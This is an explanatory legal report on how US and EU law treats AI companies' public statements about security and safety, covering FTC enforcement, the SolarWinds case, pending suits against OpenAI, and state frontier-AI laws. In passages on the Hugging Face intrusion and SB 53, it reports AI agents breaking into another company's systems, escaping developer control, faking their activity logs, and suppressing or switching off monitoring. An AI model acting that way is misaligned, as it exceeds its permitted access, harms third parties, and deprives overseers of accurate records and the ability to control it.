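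The process is also slow. The FTC announced its case against Nomad more than three years after the theft, and it finalised Illuminate's order more than four years after the breach. DFRLab notes that only a few dozen people work in the division responsible for privacy and data security, and that the agency usually resolves just a few such cases a year. An AI company may replace a model several times before the FTC resolves a case over a statement about it.

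### The agency's AI cases so far

DLA Piper counts 13 FTC cases since 2024 over "AI-washing", which means making false or exaggerated claims about AI. Five of the agency's AI cases show the range:

| Company | What it claimed | What the FTC alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv Technologies | Its AI scanner would detect weapons at entrances and ignore harmless items | The scanner missed some weapons and flagged harmless items |
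| IntelliVision | Its facial recognition software was free of gender and racial bias | The company lacked the evidence to support this |
| Workado | Its tool could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98 per cent accuracy | Tests on general text put the figure at 53 per cent |
| Air AI | Businesses that bought its AI phone agents could earn large sums and get refunds | Many buyers lost money and did not receive the refunds |
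| CMG | Its "Active Listening" tool used conversations picked up by smart devices to target advertisements | There was no such tool, and the company resold lists of email addresses |

The media company CMG and two smaller marketing firms agreed to pay $930,000 in total, and the FTC (2026) finalised their orders on 27 August. Because they settled, the agency avoided the long process it would otherwise have needed to obtain money.

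These cases concern what a product can do or earn for its buyer. The FTC accused Evolv, which it describes as selling an "AI-powered security screening system", of overstating how well the system found weapons. The case did not involve hacking. The FTC has apparently not yet brought a complaint over what an AI developer said about a vulnerability in its own model or assistant.

The FTC could probably apply the same reasoning to some security claims. If a company said that attacks on its agent succeed 1 per cent of the time, but found a rate of 30 per cent in its own tests, the case would closely resemble Workado's. OpenAI's description of attacks on Atlas as "increasingly difficult and costly" would be much harder to test. The law on deception therefore gives companies some reason to avoid publishing figures, although Nomad's experience suggests that vague language isn't completely safe.

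The FTC can also cancel a settlement order. In December 2025 it reopened and cancelled its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. The agency had come to think that its earlier complaint was too broad in accusing Rytr of giving others the means to deceive people.

### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 30 September 2026, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible safety risks from their products (Walker, 2026, *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*). The investigation began before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

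Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. An unnamed source quoted in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

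To build a case like Nomad's, the FTC would need this combination of the company's public claims and its engineers' records. It could also obtain the logs that Casar requested from OpenAI but did not get. But a demand for documents is not an accusation, and the FTC often investigates companies without bringing a case. It may also be more interested in what the agents did than in what the companies said about them.

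How the FTC chooses its targets deserves some attention. Anthropic has warned investors that it will probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. Walker reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into supporting rules that would keep out smaller competitors. Ferguson also co-chairs a government task force on advanced AI. This would not make a well-documented complaint wrong, but it lets the companies argue that the agency is treating them unequally.

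The FTC's stated policy gives only a rough idea of what it will pursue. In its April testimony, it promised to address unlawful conduct on privacy and data security "while promoting data-driven innovation", alongside priorities such as fraud and hidden fees. DLA Piper quotes Ferguson as saying that the AI cases encourage growth by "targeting bad actors who undermine innovation through deception". This suggests he thinks action against false claims helps honest AI companies.

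In a proposed policy statement from July 2026, the FTC warned that companies risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" their models' answers to comply with state AI laws, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. The FTC's reasoning, as Fentonmiller (2026) explains in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, is that consumers expect the most accurate answers possible because companies market their models as helpful, so a company deceives them if it secretly steers its model towards some other goal.

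Fentonmiller objects that the FTC identifies no false advertisement or deceived consumer, and that the theory conflicts with constitutional protection for speech. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself the judge of truth. They want the agency to withdraw the proposal and return to protecting consumers.

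The proposal's reasoning could affect security statements, although the proposal is not about security. If "helpful" implies a promise of accuracy, then comparing an agent to a trustworthy, security-aware colleague could imply a promise that it will resist simple tricks. The second inference is arguably easier to defend, because the company mentions security. The critics' objection would still apply unless the FTC could show that real customers understood the comparison that way.

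### Voluntary commitments as promises to consumers

The same test could apply to the commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. The companies also published these commitments, and DFRLab notes that the FTC can base a deception case on public statements about security, as well as on advertisements and privacy policies. A company that kept displaying a commitment after abandoning it would be making a false statement about its current practice.

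A broken promise wasn't necessarily deceptive when the company made it, since the company may have meant it and then changed its plans. The FTC would have a better case if the company never intended to comply, or if it went on using the promise to attract customers. Loose wording, such as the terms that let Google exclude jailbreaks from its bounty, would also make the case harder to prove.

Materiality is probably the biggest obstacle to an FTC case. Few people choose a chatbot because its maker pays researchers for reports, and many have never heard of the commitments. A business customer that asked about security before signing a contract and received the commitments in reply would be a much better witness. The FTC can protect business customers too, as it did the small businesses that bought CMG's service.

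On 29 September 2026, leading AI companies signed a new pledge at the White House to police their own development. Walker writes that the rules were similar to what the companies were already doing. If so, a company that broke the pledge would probably also contradict its own published policies. The FTC could base a case on those policies, which customers are more likely to have read than the pledge.

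## What courts have ruled, and the cases now pending

Nomad and Illuminate both settled with the FTC, so no judge had to decide what their security promises meant. Judges have decided such questions in lawsuits by customers, shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that polices what companies tell investors. Hardly any of these rulings concern AI, but the disputed statements closely resemble those AI companies publish.

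### The puffery defence

A company accused of making a false statement often asks the judge to dismiss the case before the plaintiff has seen any internal records, and it can succeed by showing that the statement was puffery. Judges usually ask whether evidence could prove the statement true or false, and whether a reasonable reader would give it any weight. "Our staff must use complex passwords" is a factual claim because someone could check the passwords, but "We are committed to high security" is usually puffery because nobody can say how much commitment would make it true.

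A court may treat a vague phrase as a statement of fact if the company uses it to answer a precise question, or if the details around it give it a definite meaning. Judges differ on how much weight to give this context, so two companies can publish similar sentences and get different rulings.

The timing of the defence also helps companies. Plaintiffs often need a company's emails and test results to prove that a security claim was false, but they usually get them only if the judge lets the case continue. A company whose claims are vague may therefore never have to hand over those records.

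### The SEC's case against SolarWinds

In 2020 attackers, widely thought to be from Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' Orion software, which potentially gave them access to thousands of the company's customers. The SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. This was the agency's first cybersecurity case against an individual security chief.

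Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, dismissed most of the SEC's case on 18 July 2024. At that stage, a judge must generally assume that the SEC's factual allegations are true, according to National Law Review. Engelmayer was therefore deciding which statements could amount to fraud if the SEC later proved those allegations.

The surviving claims concerned the Security Statement, a page on SolarWinds' website. It described the company's password policy and its access controls, which limit what each employee can reach. The SEC alleged that internal messages showed both were poor, and cited the password "solarwinds123" as an example. McDermott Will & Emery's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation* quotes the judge as finding that, on the alleged facts, SolarWinds "fell way short of even basic requirements of corporate cybersecurity health".

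The defendants argued that investors could not base a fraud claim on a page meant for customers. Engelmayer disagreed because anyone could read the page, which made it part of the "total mix of information" available to investors, according to *SolarWinds Dismissed*, a history of the case by the lawyers Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues. This is probably the most important part of the ruling for AI companies with public shareholders, because most of their security statements appear on pages written for users or developers.

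The court dismissed the SEC's claims over SolarWinds' press releases, blog posts and podcasts. Judge Engelmayer called these statements "non-actionable corporate puffery". Cleary Gottlieb's *SDNY Court Dismisses Several SEC Claims Against SolarWinds and its CISO* gives "commitment to high security" as an example of the wording. The statements described the same company as the Security Statement did and, if the SEC's alleged facts were right, gave a similarly false impression. The Security Statement carried more legal risk only because it was more specific.

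The SEC also lost on the risk warnings in SolarWinds' filings, which had told investors that the company's systems were vulnerable to attackers, including those working for foreign states. It lost, too, on the two reports that SolarWinds filed in December 2020 after discovering the attack. The SEC said these reports left out important facts. Judge Engelmayer replied that investors had to read them as early accounts of an ongoing investigation, and that the SEC was relying on hindsight.

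That reasoning would help an AI company whose first account of an incident turns out to be too mild because the company had not yet learned all the facts. OpenAI's July disclosure about Hugging Face is an obvious case where it might apply. The reasoning gives much less protection to a company that leaves out something it already knows.

Two further claims failed. The SEC argued that weak cybersecurity broke the rules on internal accounting controls, but Engelmayer held that those rules concern financial transactions. He also held that misclassifying two security incidents did not show that the company's whole system for reporting problems to management was defective.

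### How the case ended

The surviving claims looked weaker once both sides had examined the evidence. In April 2025 SolarWinds and Brown asked for judgment without a trial. In a list of facts that both sides agreed on, the SEC accepted that SolarWinds had, at the time in question, given employees access according to their roles, enforced password complexity and tested its software for vulnerabilities, all of which the Security Statement described.

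This suggests that the alarming internal messages weren't typical of how the company worked. It doesn't prove that every sentence on the page was accurate, since a company can enforce a password rule on most systems and miss some.

The parties announced a settlement in principle in July 2025 but never completed it. On 20 November the SEC dropped the remaining claims "with prejudice", so it cannot bring them again. SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing, and the only condition they accepted was giving up any claims against the government over the lawsuit. Tannenbaum and colleagues connect the decision to both the evidence and the SEC's new priorities under the Trump administration.

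The 2024 opinion still stands. Other judges don't have to follow it, because it comes from a trial court, but lawyers can cite it for the distinction between the website's specific claims and the podcasts' general ones. The case shows what kind of statement can get a company into court, but very little about what would make the company lose, because no judge or jury decided whether the Security Statement was false.

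### Whether such suits discourage candour

Many security officers thought the case would do harm even if the SEC was right about SolarWinds. Their job is to find weaknesses and describe them bluntly, often to persuade executives to pay for repairs. If a regulator can later quote those descriptions as evidence of fraud, staff may write less down, and flaws may go unfixed for longer. Four groups filed briefs supporting the defendants, including former government officials represented by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

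The usual reply is that candid internal statements get a company into trouble only when its public statements contradict them. SolarWinds could have corrected or removed any sentence its engineers knew was wrong. Tannenbaum and colleagues similarly advise companies to base public statements on verified technical facts.

The reply is partly convincing, because nobody forces a company to publish a page praising its password security. It is weaker on the risk that outsiders will misread internal records. An engineer who wants a bigger budget writes about what is broken and seldom adds that everything else works. The facts the SEC accepted in 2025 suggest that it may have misread the records in this way, and by then Brown had been a defendant for about a year and a half.

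AI companies produce a lot of such material because they hire people, and now use models, to attack their own products. A report that an agent obeyed hidden instructions in 40 tests would look terrible in a complaint that didn't mention the thousands of tests the agent passed. Companies can reduce this risk by recording how many attacks they tried and publishing the share that succeeded.

### Rulings that came out differently

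Other judges have been more willing to let claims over vague assurances go forward. The credit bureau Equifax told investors for years that its data security was strong. When shareholders sued after its 2017 breach, the company argued that these statements were puffery. In 2019 a federal judge in Georgia let them sue over several of the statements, partly because protecting data was so central to Equifax's business. The company later settled for $149 million. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that sells an agent with access to people's email.

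In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled on a case in which a company fixed a flaw without announcing it, as AI companies often do. In March 2018, Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private profile data for about three years. It fixed the flaw without telling the public. An internal memo had warned that disclosure would attract regulators. In its next two quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed.

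The court held that shareholders could sue over those reports, because a warning that something might happen can mislead if it already has. It reasoned that fixing the flaw didn't make it unimportant, since Google's business depends on users' trust. The court also agreed that Alphabet's general statements about protecting privacy were too vague to support a claim. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

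The hotel company Marriott won its case in 2022 on a ground other than puffery. Shareholders complained that it had stressed the importance of protecting customer data while attackers were inside its reservation system. Another federal appeals court pointed out that data security could be very important to Marriott even if the company was bad at it, so the breach did not make the statement false. Many effort statements can usefully be read the same way, because they describe a company's priorities but not its results.

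SolarWinds' shareholders had more success than the SEC. A judge in Texas let their class action continue in 2022, and the company settled it for $26 million. A company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial, so settlements like these don't prove that anyone lied. But a company can pay heavily for a security statement even if no court finds it false.

### What private plaintiffs have to show

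A regulator can act on a statement that was likely to mislead people, but a customer who sues usually has to show that the statement misled her and that she lost something as a result.

In 2012 hackers published about 6.5 million LinkedIn users' passwords. The company's privacy policy had promised protection with "industry standard protocols and technology". Two paying members sued, and in 2013 a California judge dismissed their case, *In re LinkedIn User Privacy Litigation*. He was not persuaded that they had paid for better security, because they had not claimed to have read the promise and LinkedIn made the same promise to people who paid nothing.

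One of the plaintiffs then amended her complaint to allege that she had read the policy before subscribing and would not have bought the subscription, or not at that price, had she known the truth. In 2014 the judge let her claim over that promise continue. The promise and the breach were the same as in the earlier ruling, but she now alleged that she had paid in reliance on the promise.

Few users of an AI assistant could honestly say this. A spokesperson's reply to a reporter is a particular problem, because most customers had already subscribed by then. Their best argument is probably that they kept paying, or left their email connected, because the company said the flaw was fixed.

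Injury is even harder to prove when a researcher finds the flaw before an attacker does. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, but had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 could not seek damages in federal court, because the risk that someone might see the error had not materialised. Customers whose email an attacker could have read, but apparently didn't, are in a similar position.

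The terms of service may also limit a customer's claim. OpenAI's 2024 consumer terms offered the service "as is" and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. They also required American users to arbitrate most disputes individually unless they opted out within 30 days. The Supreme Court has generally enforced such clauses since *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), even though few people will arbitrate over a $20 subscription.

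Some state laws don't allow a company to disclaim responsibility for its own fraud, and arbitration clauses don't bind a state, because its attorney general never accepted the terms. This helps explain why public officials have brought many of the most serious cases against AI companies.

### The cases now pending

Courts have apparently not yet ruled on whether any of the disputed statements in the pending cases were deceptive. Many of the plaintiffs' allegations concern safety (what a model may say or do to people) rather than security (whether outsiders can break into a product or make it leak data).

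| Matter | Brought by | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Mixpanel class action | People affected by the November 2025 breach | Security of customer data |
| Florida's suit against OpenAI, 1 June 2026 | State attorney general | Safety assurances about ChatGPT |
| Letter to OpenAI, 3 August 2026 | 15 attorneys general | Hugging Face intrusion and what OpenAI said about it |
| Hacking suit against OpenAI, 29 September 2026 | A legal nonprofit | What OpenAI's agents did |
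| Separate suits against OpenAI, 14 October 2026 | Seven states | Mostly safety, with some claims about agents |
| Suit against several AI companies, 12 November 2026 | Nonprofits | Danger of advanced AI |
| California's suit against OpenAI, 16 November 2026 | State attorney general | Assurances about monitoring and containing models |

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT was safe. It quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and alleges that the company rushed tests of its GPT-4o model into one week. OpenAI could reply that a statement about its mission is puffery or, as Marriott argued, that a safety failure doesn't make the statement false.

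Florida's claim that OpenAI misrepresented its testing is stronger, because testing leaves records. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI promised one research team 20 per cent of its computing power but gave the team 1 or 2 per cent. Anyone with the usage logs could check that, but it would be harder to show that ordinary consumers cared about the promise.

Florida's test for deception is close to the FTC's, so the state can rely on what a reasonable consumer would have understood. It seeks up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If it wins, other states could use the same reasoning against specific security claims, but the deception count does not depend on a vulnerability.

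In their August letter, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told OpenAI to preserve records about the Hugging Face intrusion, including everything relating to its public statements. They also asked the company to stop such tests until it could show that it could run them safely. They didn't ask it to hand anything over, though the title of the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* suggests a more forceful request. The preservation request still matters because a court can punish a company that destroys evidence after such a warning.

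Five of the seven states that sued OpenAI on 14 October also signed the letter. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the states accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. Most of the harms they describe involve children, medical advice and suicide. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

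California's case against OpenAI comes closest to testing a security statement. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its experimental models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments. California says these statements misled people because OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

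The state also compares what OpenAI told investigators with what it told the public. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Leaving out the others may not have misled anyone if they were trivial, but California says it can't tell whether they were, because OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all of them.

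OpenAI's spokesperson said that California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that "we take misalignment seriously". *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also reports that OpenAI said it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. A court could check these last two claims, and they will probably help the company more than its assurance that it takes misalignment seriously.

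California's main difficulty may be showing that the assurances mattered to consumers, because few people choose a chatbot for the quality of its maker's test environment. The state's second claim, which does not depend on a false statement, avoids this problem. The state argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights the public shares. It is seeking court orders, repayment of money and profits, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant. It also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

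Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI, arguing that the company broke California's computer crime law when its agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group relies on a state law in force since January. The law prevents a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

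The suit doesn't depend on a misleading statement, but OpenAI's public account could be important evidence because the computer crime law covers access that someone "knowingly" makes or causes. OpenAI has said that it learned of the attack only afterwards. The nonprofit alleges that the company already knew its agents were running amok, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The law barring the autonomy defence doesn't obviously settle what OpenAI knew. The court may also have to decide whether a nonprofit can sue over a break-in at another organisation.

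Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups cite company leaders' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. California makes a similar argument, pointing out that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

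A risk warning can therefore help a company defend against a deception claim, because the company disclosed the danger, but the warning also makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI's statement that prompt injection may never be fully solved could have both effects if someone lost money because of an attack on Atlas. Still, a company that hid a known danger would usually be in a worse position than one that disclosed it, once its records came out.

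The class action over the breach at Mixpanel, OpenAI's former analytics supplier, is the most conventional of these cases. OpenAI's statement that "this was not a breach of OpenAI's systems" may help to show who was careless, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI had promised customers that it would protect data it passed to other firms. The plaintiffs will also have to show how losing the limited data involved harmed them.

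### Anthropic's shareholders

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, which added a large group of people who can sue if a misleading statement costs them money. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company already had public shareholders. Fraud law also protected Anthropic's earlier investors, but they were mostly large investors who could ask questions before they bought. Members of the public have little to rely on except what the company publishes.

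Companies face the strictest liability for false statements in the registration statement, the document they file before selling shares to the public. If it misstates an important fact, buyers who can trace their shares to it can generally sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them or that they read the false statement. For statements elsewhere, such as a blog post about a security flaw the company has fixed, shareholders must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that they lost money as a result when the truth came out.

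Shareholders can prove reliance more easily than customers can. Since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts have presumed that the price of a widely traded share reflects public information, so a buyer who trusted the price can count as having relied on a statement she never saw. After the SolarWinds ruling, that statement could be on a page that Anthropic wrote for developers. A small flaw may not move the share price, in which case shareholders have no loss to recover. But Anthropic depends much more heavily on Claude than Microsoft does on Copilot, so a serious flaw in Claude could affect Anthropic's shares more than a similar flaw in Copilot would affect Microsoft's.

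Risk factors, the part of a filing that lists what could go wrong, give a company some protection. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question. If a court later held the company responsible for something its agents did, shareholders would struggle to claim that they had not been warned.

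The Alphabet ruling limits this protection. Anthropic could not safely warn that an agent "might" cause damage if it knew that one already had and the damage was important to investors. Its warning about disproportionate government scrutiny is better drafted in this respect, because Anthropic writes that the scrutiny will probably *continue*, so investors can tell that it has already begun. The company will have to keep its other risk factors up to date in the same way.

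Listed companies must also report important cybersecurity incidents to investors and describe each year how they manage such risks. Shareholders can compare these filings with Anthropic's launch posts, its bounty policy and its replies to reporters. Even an accurate text could cause trouble if it contradicts another.

### How a court might read the invented reply

A plaintiff's lawyer reading the invented reply to a reported flaw would focus almost entirely on the second of its three sentences, which contains the claims about the patch and about harm.

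Engelmayer would almost certainly have called "We take security seriously" puffery, since it is no more specific than a "commitment to high security". The company could also cite the Marriott ruling to argue that it can take security seriously and still have a serious flaw. A plaintiff might have a better chance if the company sold security as its main product, as the Equifax ruling suggests, or if records showed that it had disbanded its security team the week before making the statement. Even then, she would have a stronger case if she sued over a more specific statement.

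**"The issue has been fixed..."** is a statement of fact about a particular flaw at a particular time, so it is much closer to SolarWinds' claims about passwords. A plaintiff could show that the same attack still worked on the day of the statement. The company would probably answer that "the issue" meant only the attack the researcher reported. If the company had tested only the researcher's exact wording, and its engineers had said other wordings would still work, a court could well find the sentence misleading.

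The FTC doesn't need to prove intent, but a shareholder suing over a press reply does, so a company that honestly believed its fix was complete, as Perplexity may have, would have a strong defence against that suit. The SolarWinds ruling on early reports would also help a company that had written that its fix appeared to work and that its investigation was continuing, but the invented company said neither.

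The claim that "no customers were affected" is the riskiest part of the reply because it is a statement of fact, customers care about it, and the company can rarely be certain that it is true. A plaintiff or the FTC could ask what the company had checked before making it.

The word "customers" could also cause a dispute. Xinhua reports that OpenAI said the July intrusion did not affect customer data, while Hugging Face said that someone had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements can be true if each company meant its own customers. But a court would ask what a reasonable reader understood, and someone who used both services might have read OpenAI's statement as reassurance about both.

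Proving this claim false would also solve the plaintiff's hardest problem, which is showing an injury. A customer who can show that an attacker read her email has evidence of both the false statement and the injury. If she can show only that the flaw existed, she may have evidence of neither, and the logs she would need to find out whether her email was read are on the company's servers.

No court would take "always" literally in the statement "We are always working to make our models more robust..." The rest of the statement describes an effort, and even a plaintiff with records showing that the work had stopped would have to explain why such a vague sentence affected her decision.

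A court would probably treat **"...while keeping them useful"** as a goal or an opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a registration statement, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion can still mislead investors if the company omits facts about the opinion's basis that they would expect to know. Suppose a company's tests had shown that a cheap defence stopped most attacks without making the product less useful. If the company then told investors in a filing that it had to accept the remaining risk to keep the product useful, they could argue that it should have mentioned those tests. That argument would be weak against the invented reply, which doesn't specify what the company gave up or what risk it left in place.

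## Laws that attach duties or penalties to security statements

A company can avoid many deception claims by publishing less. The invented reply would have carried less legal risk without its second sentence, but customers would have learned nothing about the flaw. Some newer laws limit how much companies can withhold by requiring them to report or publish particular facts. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for the most powerful AI models, and the European Union has one for most software.

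### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law usually doesn't cover a company that builds an assistant on someone else's model, however many customers it has.

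A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, protects unreleased models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and responds to safety incidents. When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them. It may black out sensitive passages, but it must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

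The company must also follow its own framework. If it doesn't, California can seek a penalty without showing that the promise mattered to customers, which the FTC would have to show.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids every frontier developer to make a statement that is "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risk its models pose, or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about "its implementation of, or compliance with, its frontier AI framework". Both bans exempt good-faith statements, provided they were "reasonable under the circumstances".

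The exception covers only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable. If a company's spokesperson sincerely believed a claim that nobody had checked, the claim was made in good faith but may not have been reasonable. The exception is still more generous than the FTC's test, under which an honest mistake can be deceptive. Legislators added it late, while narrowing the bill, and also lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

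The maximum is now $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause covers only large developers, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the full text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk therefore breaks the law but faces no fine under it.

Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can't obtain the reports under the state's public records law and will get only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027.

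### Why SB 53 misses most product flaws

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

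A flaw that leaks a customer's email falls far below this threshold. Microsoft's statement that EchoLeak had been fixed before customers were affected was about the confidentiality of office documents. SB 53 was not yet in force, but it would not have covered the statement even if it had been false and Microsoft had been a frontier developer.

The reporting duty is also narrow. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

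- someone gains access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

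Under the first of these, a company would not have to report the theft of its best model's weights unless somebody was hurt.

According to Mission Local, Jonathan Snow of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August 2026 that even the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report. This is easy to accept for the first three kinds of event, since nobody died and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. It is less clear for the fourth, because METR reported later that month that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. They were being tested on hacking, not deception, so the exclusion for tests might not apply. The question would then be whether their behaviour showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to decide that.

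According to Boone, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. This more closely resembles the fourth kind of incident, because the agents were in use and not just being tested. If OpenAI also reported it to the state, that report is confidential.

### Enforcement of SB 53 so far

The first public accusation came about five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) noted that SB 53 now made those commitments binding. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed the accusation and told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws. The Midas Project can't sue under SB 53, and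 the Attorney General has apparently not brought a case over the release.

At the August hearing, committee chair Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had predicted this difficulty. The law has no systematic check on compliance, so the Attorney General has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. SB 53 does protect employees who work on safety incidents if they report a violation to him.

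California's November lawsuit against OpenAI may not test SB 53 directly. The first page of the California Attorney General's complaint cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, neither of which requires the state to show a risk of 50 deaths. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws. A court could well treat OpenAI's disputed assurances about monitoring and testing as statements about managing catastrophic risk.

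In August, OpenAI called for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may be sincere, but it came a month after OpenAI disclosed an attack that the law hadn't required it to report.

### New York and Illinois

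New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow California's law. New York amended its act in March 2026, before it took effect, partly to align it with California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the penalties by 90%. New York also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

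| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
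| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

The shorter deadlines matter less than they seem to, at least in New York, because companies have to report only critical safety incidents, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows that New York's definition of these largely repeats California's. But a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services can write rules, so it could clarify doubtful cases. Large developers must also file a statement of their identity and ownership with the department and help pay for its work, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*.

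Illinois's audits are a bigger change. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* says the other two states have no equivalent requirement. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance, and the law also has rules on publishing the results. An auditor could find out whether a company ran the tests its framework describes, without waiting for a leak or a lawsuit. But the framework covers catastrophic risk, so an auditor would have no particular reason to check whether the company had really fixed a chatbot flaw. The company also chooses its auditor, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says no audits are required before 2028.

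### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, covers "products with digital elements", which means nearly all commercial hardware and software that can connect to a device or a network. It has no threshold of 50 deaths, but it exempts a few sectors with their own rules, such as medical devices and cars.

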